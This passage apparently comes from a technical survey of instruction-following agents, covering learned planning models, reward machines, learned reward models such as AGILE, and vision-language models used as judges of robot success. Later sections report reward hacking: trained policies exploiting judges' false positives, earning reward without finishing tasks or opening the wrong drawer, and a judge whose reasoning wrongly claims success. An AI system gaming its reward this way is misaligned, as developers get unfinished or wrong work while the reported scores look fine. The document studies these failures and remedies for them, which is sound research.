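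A program can learn such rules if it has the predicates. In the method Geffner describes, the program combines the predicates into a large pool of candidate features, gives more complicated features a higher weight, and looks for the set with the lowest total weight that supports a policy solving all the training problems. Bonet and Geffner (2022), in *Language-Based Causal Representation Learning*, report that graph neural networks can replace the fixed pool of features, and that the resulting policies solved every test problem in some difficult domains.

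Ståhlberg and Geffner trained such a network by reinforcement learning, with a reward of −1 for each step before the goal. Their method handles problems with billions of states. Like a BabyAI agent, the network learns one policy by trial and error, but its input is the complete set of true atoms, the goal atoms and a list of the actions currently possible. So it doesn't have to learn what the goal means or find out what is in the next room.

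### Geffner's argument

Geffner thinks research on learning agents should take more from planning than it does. The argument runs as follows:

1. Agents generalise to new situations by reusing pieces of knowledge in new combinations.
2. Formal languages with a defined meaning supply such pieces and explain why they carry over to new situations.
3. Programs can learn descriptions in these languages from data, so people don't have to write them.
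4. Learning should therefore aim at descriptions in such languages.

Many deep learning researchers would accept the claim about reuse. Geffner quotes Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio, who also attribute this kind of generalisation to "recomposable pieces" of knowledge and hope to get those pieces by designing better network architectures. Geffner objects that researchers often describe the assumptions behind such designs only vaguely, so even when a network scores well on a test, it is unclear what it has learned.

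A schema makes clearer predictions about a new maze. Because pick-up(o, x) has variables for the object and the place, it applies to the fiftieth object in a maze as well as to the first. The predictions can still be wrong if the schema is wrong.

Some evidence that programs can learn schemas comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A program received a graph of the three-disk version. Each node was a state, with nothing to show what the state looked like, and each edge was a legal move. The program searched for the simplest set of schemas and predicates that would generate exactly that graph. It found a single schema, for moving a disk, and one predicate with two uses. If $x$ and $y$ are different objects, $p(x, y)$ means that $y$ is on $x$, while $p(x, x)$ means that nothing is on $x$. The schema and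 predicate are correct for any number of disks and pegs.

Bonet and Geffner's example is closer to BabyAI. An agent moves along a row of three cells and can carry one of two packages at a time. Its hands are empty in 27 states and it is carrying a package in 18. The graph of these 45 states has 96 edges, labelled "move", "pick" or "drop". The simplest description that fits the graph has three schemas and five predicates, which turn out to mean, for example, "the agent is at cell x" and "package p is in cell x". The same description works for grids of any size with any number of packages.

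What the program learns depends on the example it is given. From a graph with only one package, it learned a predicate for "the package is in cell x" that cannot specify which package. From a row of only two cells, it learned nothing about which cells are adjacent, because there were no non-adjacent cells to compare. Both descriptions fit their graphs perfectly but fail on larger problems. A neural agent that has never seen a red object other than a key can make a similar mistake. Preferring the simplest description helps only if the training example is rich enough, and here people chose the example.

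Geffner proposes that a formal language should specify what to learn, but is happy for neural networks to do the learning and doesn't claim that formal languages are the only way to generalise. Part of the motivation is now out of date. Geffner cites BabyAI agents that needed millions of trials and still fell short of 100%, but Hui and colleagues' 2020 agent did much better. The complaint about explanation still stands, because that agent's scores on nine-room mazes give no reason to expect similar scores on mazes with ninety rooms.

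### Objections

A graph of states helps the program a lot because it shows exactly where every move leads and when two routes end in the same state. A camera doesn't provide this information, because two pictures of the same room can differ in almost every pixel. Geffner agrees that extracting the state variables from raw data is a key obstacle, but calls it a solvable technical problem and points out that the Hanoi program found the positions of the disks without being told that there were any disks. That result is a good reply to the claim that people must supply the variables, but it doesn't show how to get from pictures to the graph.

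Another objection is that the predicates may be unable to express a goal. The predicates for the locked-door mission can express "open the door" and "hold the ball", but no set of those atoms means "leave the room tidy". Someone can add a predicate for tidiness, or a program can learn one, but either way someone has to decide which rooms count as tidy, and that is as hard as writing a verifier for the word. Bonet and Geffner acknowledge that the STRIPS language itself is unsuited to continuous or random changes, and say that learning about these would require a different target language.

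### Learning schemas from less information

Later methods have needed much less than a complete graph. Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2024), in *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone*, introduced SIFT, an algorithm that sees only sequences of actions, such as

pick(ball, A), move(A, B), drop(ball, B), pick(ball, B)

SIFT assumes that an action never makes true something that is already true, or makes false something that is already false. It then tests guesses about which actions can change a hidden predicate. Suppose only picking up and dropping the ball can change a predicate about the ball. Each action must reverse the other's effect, so the two have to alternate. They do in this sequence, so SIFT keeps the guess, and the predicate means "the agent is holding the ball" or its opposite. Now suppose that only picking up the ball can change the predicate. The sequence contains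 two pick-ups with no action between them that could reverse the change, so the same change would have to happen twice in a row, and SIFT rejects the guess. The remaining guesses become the learned predicates, and an action's preconditions are whatever was true every time it occurred.

Gösgens and colleagues proved that, with suitable data, SIFT learns a domain equivalent to the hidden one. They tested it on 14 planning domains, using five random action sequences for each. In 12 of them, the learned domain passed every check on larger problems, and SIFT needed sequences of 25 to 800 actions. It failed on Sokoban and on Grid, a domain with keys and locks that Bonet and Geffner describe as similar to MiniGrid. On Grid it passed none of the checks, even with sequences of 10,000 actions, because an agent acting at random soon reached dead ends where it could no longer get to most of the world.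 When the researchers removed the dead ends by adding an action for relocking doors, 800 actions were enough. Learning a model therefore doesn't remove the exploration problem that makes sparse rewards difficult.

SIFT also receives the object and place of each action, as in pick(ball, A), whereas the BabyAI action is just "pick up". *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025) showed how to learn a sliding-tile puzzle from the bare labels "up", "down", "left" and "right", provided the learner also sees where the tiles are. Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information*, combined the two methods and worked out how much a learner has to observe. The table shows their example of an agent that delivers packages on a grid.

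| Actions as the learner sees them | What else it must observe |
|---|---|
| move(from, to), pick(object, cell), drop(object, cell) | nothing |
| move(to), pick(object), drop | nothing |
| right, up, …, pick(object), drop | the agent's cell, and which cells lie next to each other in each direction |
| right, up, …, pick, drop | the same, plus which package is in the agent's cell (at most one) |

In each case, the algorithm works out on its own that the agent can be holding something. The last row rests on a theorem, and the experiments with this example cover only the rows above it. The paper gives BabyAI as an example of the kind of actions in that last row, but BabyAI would be harder still. Its agent sees the grid relative to itself instead of knowing which cell it is in, has to turn to face things, and tries many actions that do nothing, whereas these algorithms learn from sequences in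 which every action was possible.

Methods that learn from images have either given up reusable schemas or relied on knowledge from another source. *STRIPS-WM* (2026) learns a planning model from images without being given any predicates, but the model consists of unnamed true-or-false bits, 9 for a world of toy blocks and 35 for a simulated dinner table, and their meanings differ between domains. Its actions also have no variables, so the dinner-table model needs 70 separate actions and lacks the reusable schemas that Geffner's argument depends on. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (2026) does learn preconditions and effects with variables from images, but it must be given the list of predicates and actions. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) uses a pretrained vision-language model to recognise predicates in images, so part of its knowledge comes from that model's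 training data.

### Reward machines

A designer can also give the agent the facts that matter for a task and let it learn how to bring them about. Suppose the instruction is "open the door, then pick up the ball". Let $o$ be true at a step when the agent opens the door, and $b$ at a step when it picks up the ball. In temporal logic, the instruction becomes

$$\mathbf{F}(o \wedge \mathbf{F}\,b)$$

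where $\mathbf{F}$ means "now or at some later step". A reward machine with three states can check this formula as the agent acts.

| State of the machine | Meaning | What changes it | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | door not opened yet | $o$ | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ | door opened, ball still to come | $b$ | $u_2$ | 1 |
| $u_2$ | finished | | | |

If the agent picks up the ball first, the machine stays in $u_0$. When the agent then opens the door, the machine moves to $u_1$, and the agent has to drop the ball and pick it up again to earn the reward. If $b$ meant "the agent is carrying the ball", the agent would instead get the reward one step after opening the door.

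*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) describes the link between such a machine and the world as a labelling function, $\mathcal{L}(s)$, which returns the propositions that are true in state $s$. For $o$ and $b$, the state has to include what the agent has just done. The policy, $\pi(a \mid s, u)$, also receives the machine's state $u$. The agent learns how doors work by trial and error, as in BabyAI. But in nearly all of this research, researchers program the labelling function by hand, using the simulator's internal data.

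### Learning what the propositions mean

Li and colleagues wanted to avoid programming the labelling function. Their agent starts with a fixed set of recorded trajectories, in which each state has labels such as "red" or "triangle", and trains a classifier to predict the labels. After that, it gets no external labels or rewards. Given a new reward machine, it uses the classifier to decide which propositions are true, runs the machine on the results, and learns from the rewards the machine outputs.

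These rewards can be too rare to learn from, so the agent also estimates how close it is to success. For every proposition, it learns from the recordings how quickly it could make the proposition true, and how quickly it could make it false. Five propositions need only ten such estimates, although they can form $2^{32}$ logically different conditions. To estimate the value of being in state $s$ with the machine in state $u$, the agent considers each way forward for the machine:

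$$V(s,u) \approx \max_{(u,u',\varphi,r)} V_\varphi(s)\,\big(r + \gamma\, v(u')\big)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the condition for moving the machine to $u'$, $r$ is the reward for that move, $V_\varphi(s)$ estimates how soon the agent can satisfy the condition, and $v(u')$ is a rough value for what comes afterwards. Suppose the agent is 20 steps from opening the door, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $v(u_1)$ is 0.7. The estimate is about $0.82 \times 0.99 \times 0.7 \approx 0.57$. At five steps from the door, it rises to about 0.66. The agent receives extra reward for such increases.

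When a condition joins propositions with "and", the agent takes the lowest of the separate estimates, which can mislead it. If it stands between a red circle and a blue triangle, both "red" and "triangle" seem close, even if the only red triangle is on the far side of the grid. Because the extra reward has the form that Ng, Harada and Russell recommended, such mistakes can slow learning but don't change which policy is best.

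Li and colleagues tested the agent on a grid of coloured shapes and on a simulated robot arm with drawers and boxes. The table compares the best recorded attempt with three agents: theirs, the same agent without the extra rewards, and one that learned to imitate the recordings from temporal-logic descriptions of them. All scores except those in the first column are average returns.

| Task | Best recording | Full method | No extra rewards | Imitation |
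|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit a red, a green, then a blue triangle | 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Keep repeating that sequence | 3 | 5.36 | 4.68 | 0.03 |
| Visit all six objects, in order of colour | 1 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Visit three colours, avoiding triangles | 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 | −0.84 |
| Lift the red box for as long as possible | 736 | 1,538 | 0 | 0 |
| Find the green box and lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |

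The robot also learned to pick up all three boxes in turn, although no recording showed it touching more than one. Knowing what each proposition meant was enough for the agent to judge a task it had never seen anyone do. It could interpret a new instruction immediately, but it still had to train a new policy from scratch for every task before it could carry the task out. A program that the researchers wrote labeled the recordings, though people could have labeled them instead.

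### Translating sentences into goals

Planners and reward machines need formal goals, but people usually give instructions in ordinary language. Language models can translate these instructions into formal goals, which is a different task from finding the plan. Li and colleagues report that ChatGPT-4o and o3 could turn English task descriptions into reward machines without any examples.

In *Learning Adaptive Planning Representations with Natural Language Guidance* (Wong, Mao and colleagues, 2023), the predicates are given and a language model supplies the goal and the missing schemas. For "Bring a hot egg to the table", the model first drafts a list of steps. If a step has no schema yet, such as heating an object, the model writes one. A classical planner then uses the schemas to search for a plan, and the agent tries it. The system keeps a schema only if it has appeared in enough plans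 and has worked often enough when the agent tried it. This catches schemas that describe the world incorrectly but not a mistranslated goal, since every step of a plan can work and still lead to something the speaker didn't ask for.

Language models can also help create predicates. In *InterPreT* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), people corrected a robot in plain English as it worked. When the robot proposed to pick up a coaster and someone explained that it was too large to grasp, GPT-4 introduced a predicate for objects that the gripper can hold and wrote a short program to test whether it was true of a given object. GPT-4 revised these programs in response to further corrections. After practising on simple tasks, the robot used a planner to tackle harder ones with more objects. In the hardest tests, it succeeded 73% of the time in simulation and 40% on real hardware.

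In *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*, Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026) describe TheoryCoder-2, which goes further by having the language model write nearly everything: the predicates, the schemas, programs that test the predicates, and a program that predicts the effects of single actions. A planner chooses the overall steps, and breadth-first search fills in the movements. An operator for moving to a place, which the system wrote for one simple game, also worked in two others, and the researchers also tested the system on BabyAI levels where the agent must pick up keys and unlock doors. People supply only a description of the goal and a few toy examples, such as an action "eat" that makes "eaten" true. But the system needs the objects' coordinates as input, and its language model was trained on a great deal of text about keys and doors, so its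 success doesn't show that an agent could work out such predicates from experience alone.

### Learned planning abstractions in BabyAI

*Learning Planning Abstractions from Language* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared planning with learned policies directly. Its system, PARL, learns from demonstrations with written descriptions. A language model turns each description into abstract actions, such as picking up the red key. Neural networks learn to predict whether an abstract action is possible in a given situation and what the situation will be afterwards. These networks serve as preconditions and effects, but they represent the state as vectors, so nobody has to name a predicate. Given a new goal, PARL searches for a sequence of abstract actions that ends with it, carries out the first action using a learned low-level policy, and plans again.

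In the test levels, the agent had to collect a series of keys, each opening the way to the next. The training missions needed at most three abstract actions, and the test missions needed at least five. In a separate test, the researchers removed everything involving red keys from the training data and then asked the agent for a red key. They compared PARL with behavioural cloning and actor-critic learning, a form of reinforcement learning that also estimates future rewards. In the lower half of the table, the agents only choose abstract actions, and a hand-written program carries them out.

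| Method | Longer: keys | Longer: all objects | Longer: two corridors | New combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Actor-critic | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PARL | 45% | 39% | 52% | 27% |
| *With a hand-written controller:* | | | | |
| Behavioural cloning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Actor-critic | 27% | 0% | 44% | 0% |
| PARL | 87% | 89% | 94% | 91% |

All the methods were nearly perfect on missions like those in training. The other agents had learned to complete short chains of keys and doors, but this didn't help them with longer ones. PARL can add steps to its plan because it has learned what each step requires. Without replanning after each action, its score on longer missions with all objects fell from 89% to 65%. The low-level policy was a greater weakness, since replacing it with the hand-written program roughly doubled most of the scores.

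The zeros for a single new combination are harder to explain, because behavioural cloning succeeded on 74% of new BabyAI instructions in Xie and colleagues' experiments. Liu and colleagues' missions are longer, which gives a policy more chances to go wrong, but their versions of the other methods may also have been weak. PARL also had some advantages over a normal BabyAI agent. It could see the whole grid, its demonstrations were already divided into abstract actions, and they included failed attempts that showed when an action was impossible.

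## Reward models learned from examples

A reward model is a function that learns from examples to judge whether an agent has satisfied an instruction. During training, it replaces the verifier, into which a programmer has to build the meaning of every instruction. This is hard to do for "build an L-like shape", and harder when the only record of an attempt is a video of a real kitchen. People can usually recognise success when they see it, so they can supply examples of it even when they can't write a rule for it.

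A reward model can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a reward for a failed attempt, and a false negative is a missing reward for a successful one. Suppose the model rewards a share $t$ of successes and a share $f$ of failures, and its errors within each group are random. An agent that succeeds with probability $p$ then earns an average of

$$t\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (t-f)\,p$$

As long as $t$ is larger than $f$, the agent that succeeds most often also receives the most reward. With $t=0.9$ and $f=0.2$, the errors slow learning but don't change which policy is best.

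Systematic errors in a reward model are worse than random ones. If the instruction is to open a door and the model rewards the agent whenever it touches one, the agent can learn to touch doors and never open them. Systematic false negatives usually do less damage than false positives like this, because the agent can still earn a reward by succeeding in some other way.

### How AGILE works

Bahdanau and colleagues trained a reward model and a policy together in a method they named AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples). The method starts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ that pairs each instruction with states that satisfy it. For "put a red circle above a blue square", an example is a picture of a grid with the two blocks in place. The dataset does not show how to get them there.

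The reward model is a network called a discriminator. Its output, $D(c,s)$, is the estimated probability that state $s$ satisfies instruction $c$. To learn this it also needs examples of failure, which AGILE takes from the agent's own attempts. An untrained agent rarely does what its instruction asks, so almost every state it visits is a genuine failure. The discriminator learns by minimising

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(c,s)\sim\mathcal{B}}\big[-\log(1-D(c,s))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(c,g)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log D(c,g)\big]$$

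where $\mathcal{B}$ is a store of states the agent has recently visited, each with the instruction it was following. The first term falls when the agent's states get low probabilities, and the second falls when the examples in the dataset get high ones. At each step the policy receives a reward of 1 if $D(c,s)$ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and it learns from these rewards by ordinary reinforcement learning.

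The discriminator keeps training as the policy changes, which gives AGILE some protection against false positives. If the agent finds a state that earns a reward without satisfying the instruction, it will visit that state often. The state then appears often in $\mathcal{B}$ as an example of failure, and the discriminator lowers its score.

Unfortunately, the same thing happens to correct states once the agent becomes good at the task. Suppose an instruction has ten goal states, each making up 10% of its examples in the dataset, and the agent spends 30% of its time in one of them. The discriminator then receives that state as a failure three times as often as it receives it as a success. The loss is lowest when

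$$D = \frac{0.1}{0.1+0.3} = 0.25$$

This is below 0.5, so the agent stops getting a reward for doing the right thing, and the policy gets worse.

Bahdanau and colleagues address this by ranking the agent's states by score and discarding the highest, which are the most likely to be real goal states. They keep only a share $\rho$ as examples of failure, and 25% worked best. Discarding three quarters of the states is reasonable because the agent earns a reward at every step it spends in a goal state, so a good policy reaches one quickly and stays there. If it arrives after 8 steps of a 30-step episode, 73% of the states it visits are goal states.

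The remedy also discards near misses, such as a red circle two squares above the blue one. The discriminator could learn most from these failures, so $\rho$ shouldn't be too small. Bahdanau and colleagues recommend tuning it for each task.

AGILE is based on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL also trains a discriminator alongside a policy, but it learns a single task without instructions. Its discriminator takes both states and actions as input, so it rewards the agent for acting like the expert. AGILE rewards the agent for reaching a state like those in the examples, by any route, so the examples can come from someone who moves differently from the agent. But a discriminator that receives only one state at a time can't check an instruction about order, such as "open the red door after you open the blue door".

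To compute the reward, GAIL takes a logarithm of the discriminator's output, while AGILE thresholds the output at 0.5. Bahdanau and colleagues originally argued that the threshold was better, then realised they had adapted GAIL's formula incorrectly. They now expect the correct version would also work, but they haven't tried it.

### Results with relations and shapes

The experiments used GridLU, the block-moving world in which Bahdanau and colleagues had tested reward prediction. The agent sees an image of the whole five-by-five grid. The first task had the same 990 instructions about spatial relations. Bahdanau and colleagues defined "above" as "in the next square up", and AGILE had to learn this from the examples. They also wrote a verifier for this task to compare the two sources of reward.

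AGILE succeeded in 99.5% of episodes, almost matching the 99.9% achieved by an agent with both the true reward and reward prediction. An agent with the true reward but no reward prediction learned more slowly than AGILE. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the reward model's early mistakes helped the agent learn. During the first 20 million steps, the model had a false positive rate of 20% to 50%, depending on $\rho$, so the agent received some rewards before it could complete the task. The rewards became harder to earn as the reward model improved. With larger values of $\rho$, training started faster, but performance began to fall after 100 to 200 million steps.

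The method needs many examples. The agent reached about 60% with 8,000 examples, but its best performance required around 130,000, more than 130 for each instruction.

In another test, Bahdanau and colleagues left 10% of the instructions out of training, and the agent did as well on these as on the rest. This shows that it hadn't simply memorised the instructions, but the test was fairly easy. Every instruction has another with the same meaning, since a red circle is above a blue square whenever the blue square is below the red circle. Unless the researchers held out both versions, the agent had usually practised the same task in different words. The main network also had help from parsed instructions, though the LSTM version still reached 97.5% on the full set.

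The second task was closer to the problem AGILE was meant to solve. The agent had to arrange four blocks into shapes such as a square, a line or a "snake", in any position or orientation. The 36 instructions had about 390 million correct final states in total, and the dataset contained 100,000 of them. Bahdanau and colleagues deliberately wrote no verifier and instead judged 200 final states by eye. The agent had made the right shape in 58% of them.

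The agent succeeded 92% of the time when the grid held only the four blocks needed, but 24% of the time when it also held four blocks of another colour. In those cases the agent usually started on the correct shape, then found other blocks in the way and couldn't recover. This suggests that the policy was weaker than the reward model, although success rates alone can't rule out that the reward model accepted some unfinished shapes.

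The researchers still wrote a program that generated correct examples of every shape, and it contained much of the information a verifier would need. In a real application, people would have to find or label pictures instead.

### Knowing the goal and knowing how to reach it

Bahdanau and colleagues argue that knowing what a completed task looks like should carry over to new situations better than knowing how to complete it. To test this, they trained a policy and a reward model as before, then made all red squares immovable. An agent told to put a red square above a blue circle now had to bring the circle to the square.

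Success on instructions that mentioned red squares fell from 98% to 52%. The researchers then froze the reward model and used it to train the policy further in the changed world, without any new examples. This raised success to 69.3%.

This result shows that a reward model can still be useful after the policy it was trained with has stopped working well. It is weaker evidence that the reward model generalises, because an immovable red square looks exactly like a movable one. Successful outcomes therefore looked the same as before, and only the policy had to adapt. A harder test would also change the blocks' appearance.

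It is also unclear why the policy didn't recover further. A few of the instructions may have become impossible, or the policy may have needed more training. The reward model may also have made errors that went uncorrected because it was frozen. Training another policy on the true reward in the changed world would help separate these explanations.

Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) made a similar argument at about the same time in *From Language to Goals*. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain a set of demonstrations. Their reward function was a neural network that took the instruction as input. In realistic visual environments, it transferred to new tasks and surroundings, whereas a policy learned directly from the same kind of data did poorly. This tests the claim better than the immovable squares did, because the surroundings looked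 different. A reward function doesn't choose actions, though, so an agent in a new building still has to learn how to earn the reward.

Zhou and Small (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, trained the reward function and the policy against each other, as AGILE does. They also generated new goals for existing trajectories so that the reward function and the policy would both learn from a wider range of instructions.

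### Vision-language models as judges

AGILE's reward model started with no knowledge of words or pictures, and needed over 100,000 examples for a five-by-five grid. A vision-language model has already been trained on a huge amount of data to connect words with images, so it may be able to judge success with few examples or none. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes this approach from asking a language model to write a reward function's code. Such code is still a verifier, but a person no longer has to write it.

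An early paper, *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), used CLIP, which turns images and sentences into vectors, as the reward model. It found that larger models did much better, and warned that the reward would be wrong if the sentence left out part of what the person wanted.

The usual way to compare the vectors is cosine similarity, as in DAIL. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found that this measure often fails to capture the parts of a sentence that determine success. They altered matching pairs of trajectories and instructions by reversing the trajectory, adding "do not" to the instruction, swapping the order of two tasks or cutting one of them out, and the altered pairs still got high scores.

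One test environment was BabyAI's GoToSeq, where the order of the tasks matters. Agents given only the usual sparse reward scored 24.9. Adding a reward based on similarity lowered the score to 12.4 or 19.4, depending on the reward model, while adding a reward for exploring unfamiliar situations raised it to 55.5. BabyAI's abstract shapes are unlike the images the reward models learned from, which probably made the results worse, but similarity rewards also failed to beat the sparse reward in the two other games tested.

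Huang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of error. They started with a correct reward for each subgoal, then removed some of the rewards in one version and added small, unwarranted rewards in the other. Adding rewards hurt learning more than removing them.

### How accurate the newer judges are

More recent systems show a general vision-language model a video of the attempt and ask whether the robot succeeded, or how much progress it made. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on scoring videos of real robots from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The best general model, GPT-5 mini, was off by 0.69 points on average.

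RoboReward also trained its own reward models. Most collections of robot videos show only successes, so the training data included failures made by cutting videos short or pairing them with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. Without these artificial failures, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45. The larger model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest error of all the models tested, at 0.67.

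Lee and colleagues then used several sources of reward to train a robot arm on two tasks. The table shows how often the arm succeeded in 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The learned reward improved the robot a great deal, though a person's judgments worked better. In simulation, too, more accurate reward models led to more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

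Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, reported less encouraging results on how far such accuracy carries over. They collected 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources and asked 13 models whether each had succeeded. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. RoboReward 8B scored 0.62, below the 0.68 of the general model from which Lee and colleagues had trained it. All five specialised models in this comparison did worse than the models they were trained from.

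The two results are compatible. Lee and colleagues tested RoboReward 8B on new tasks, but they took the videos from the same collections as its training data and created the artificial failures with the same procedure. Training on one set of failures can make a model better at spotting those failures but worse at spotting others.

The models did best when they could judge success by which object had moved. When success depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole, they did little better than chance, and none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, so newer general models may do better.

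Navasardyan and colleagues also read the reasoning of one model, Gemma 4, and found that it tended to assume success when the evidence was unclear. In one video, a robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl and the bowl is empty in every later frame, but the model's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. Longer reasoning seemed unlikely to help, because the model's wrong judgments already came with longer reasoning than its right ones. The researchers read only a small share of this one model's errors, and did so informally, but a bias towards success would make the model count failures as successes, which is the more harmful kind of error.

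Judges can also give the same trajectory different rewards when the instruction is reworded, as *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports. A BabyAI verifier can't do this, because it treats sentences with the same meaning identically.

### How policies exploit false positives

A judge's accuracy on recorded attempts doesn't show what will happen when a policy trains against it. Training changes which attempts the judge scores, and it favours those with high scores, whether or not the scores are correct. *RoboJev* (2026) presents an open judge of robot success but doesn't test what happens when a policy trains against it.

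In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to fit a nut onto a peg, using only a vision-language model's judgments as the reward. The reward rose steadily during training, but the true success rate stayed at zero. The model often classified the task as complete before the robot had finished it, so the robot could earn the reward without finishing.

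A developer who checked the true success rate would notice this at once. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a problem that is easier to miss. They used Robometer, a learned reward model for robots, to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. The table shows how training changed the share of attempts with each outcome, in percentage points.

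| Reward | Opened the middle drawer | Opened the upper drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |

Training with either learned reward made the robot better at the task but also more likely to open the wrong drawer, so a developer who checked only the success rate would have missed the problem. The policies behaved similarly on a real robot arm, where training with Robometer raised the share of wrong drawers from 8.3% to 24.2%. After training on true completion, the share was 10.0%.

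Testing Robometer's accuracy beforehand wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Given a random success and a random failure from the untrained policy's attempts, Robometer scores the success higher 85% of the time. But when the failure is opening the wrong drawer, this falls to 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure is high because the robot achieves very little in most early failures, which makes them easy to recognise.

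Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. Suppose training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The best policy then gives each trajectory the probability

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average over all attempts. Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts and 0.32 over all attempts. Successes and wrong-drawer attempts were therefore both bound to become more common at the expense of attempts that achieved little, even though wrong-drawer attempts scored slightly lower than successes.

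As the initial failures become rarer, the average rises, and an increase in one of the two remaining outcomes increasingly means a decrease in the other. If wrong drawers have the very highest scores, strong optimisation will eventually favour them over successes, and the success rate will fall. Luo and colleagues saw this in some of their runs with a simpler kind of policy.

### Remedies

The simplest way to reduce false positives is to raise the confidence threshold for success. *VLAW* (2026) found that a vision-language model answered "yes" too often when asked whether a robot had succeeded. Counting an attempt as a success only when the probability of "yes" was above 0.8 greatly reduced false positives in a sample of 40 attempts.

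Huang and colleagues use a strict threshold too, and pay the reward only once. They also reduce the reward for instructions that the model recognises too often:

$$r = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[\text{similarity} \ge \hat q\,] - p(c),\ 0\big)$$

Here $\hat q$ is the threshold and $p(c)$ is the fraction of recent steps on which the model classified instruction $c$ as satisfied. If that fraction is 40% for climbing the ladder, the reward for climbing it falls to 0.6. On GoToSeq, these changes raised the weaker agent's score from 12.4 to 37.5. Adding the exploration reward raised it to 57.7, but the exploration reward alone had already produced a score of 55.5, so the language-based reward contributed little there. The language-based reward helped more in the game Montezuma's Revenge.

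Another approach changes the instruction that the judge receives. Gumbsch and colleagues have a second vision-language model rewrite it repeatedly, and keep a new version if it leads to better judgments on a few demonstrations. They weight false positives a hundred times more heavily than false negatives. When the task was to move a can, the rewriting reduced false positives from 26.1% to zero, but the share of successes the judge recognised also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. These figures come from the same three demonstrations used to choose the wording, so the later training results are stronger evidence. On a real robot putting a lid on a pot, the new instruction worked about as well as a hand-written test of success.

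The rewritten instructions mostly add detail, such as what a nut looks like. But one describes a blue stick as red because that wording led the model to make better judgments. The wording suits that particular model and would mislead a person.

Neither of these remedies is likely to prevent the drawer problem. A threshold can't separate wrong drawers from right ones if both get nearly the same score. Gumbsch and colleagues' examples of failure are all unfinished parts of successful demonstrations, so nothing in them leads the rewriting process to exclude the wrong object. Navasardyan and colleagues found that cropping the video to the relevant part raised the best model's balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797, but most of their models' errors concerned physical details rather than the choice of object.

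Luo and colleagues propose checking the reward model on the initial policy's own attempts before training starts. Someone labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, then compares the reward model's average score for each group. This takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in one training run. The check correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions in advance. In one study, the robot had to stack a red cube with a similar cube nearby. The check predicted an increase in one of three arrangements, where the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%, while in the other two the share fell to zero.

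They also repaired the reward in simulation. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, then produces new images for Robometer to score. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its starting position, so the robot gets no credit for moving it. With this change, training raised the success rate on the drawer task by 14.1 points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by only 1.9, about the same as with the true reward. The resulting policies also did well on the real robot.

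The fix has a drawback that Luo and colleagues don't discuss. If the robot knocks over a cup on its way to the drawer, the new images show the cup standing, so the reward model can't penalise the accident.

A more general solution would be a reward model that can identify which drawer the instruction refers to. Luo and colleagues recommend training on failures in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object. RoboReward 8B was trained on videos with mismatched instructions but still gave both drawers the same average score, so the mismatches probably need to be closer to the mistakes a policy makes. AGILE collects such mistakes automatically because its examples of failure come from the policy being trained. However, it discards the highest-scoring examples, which would include many attempts that open the wrong drawer.

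## Relabelling failed attempts with instructions they satisfied

An agent told to "pick up the red ball" might pick up the blue key instead. The attempt earns no reward, but it is a correct example of "pick up the blue key". Relabelling pairs a past trajectory with an instruction it did satisfy, so the agent can learn from it as a success. Without relabelling, most of an untrained agent's attempts would be wasted.

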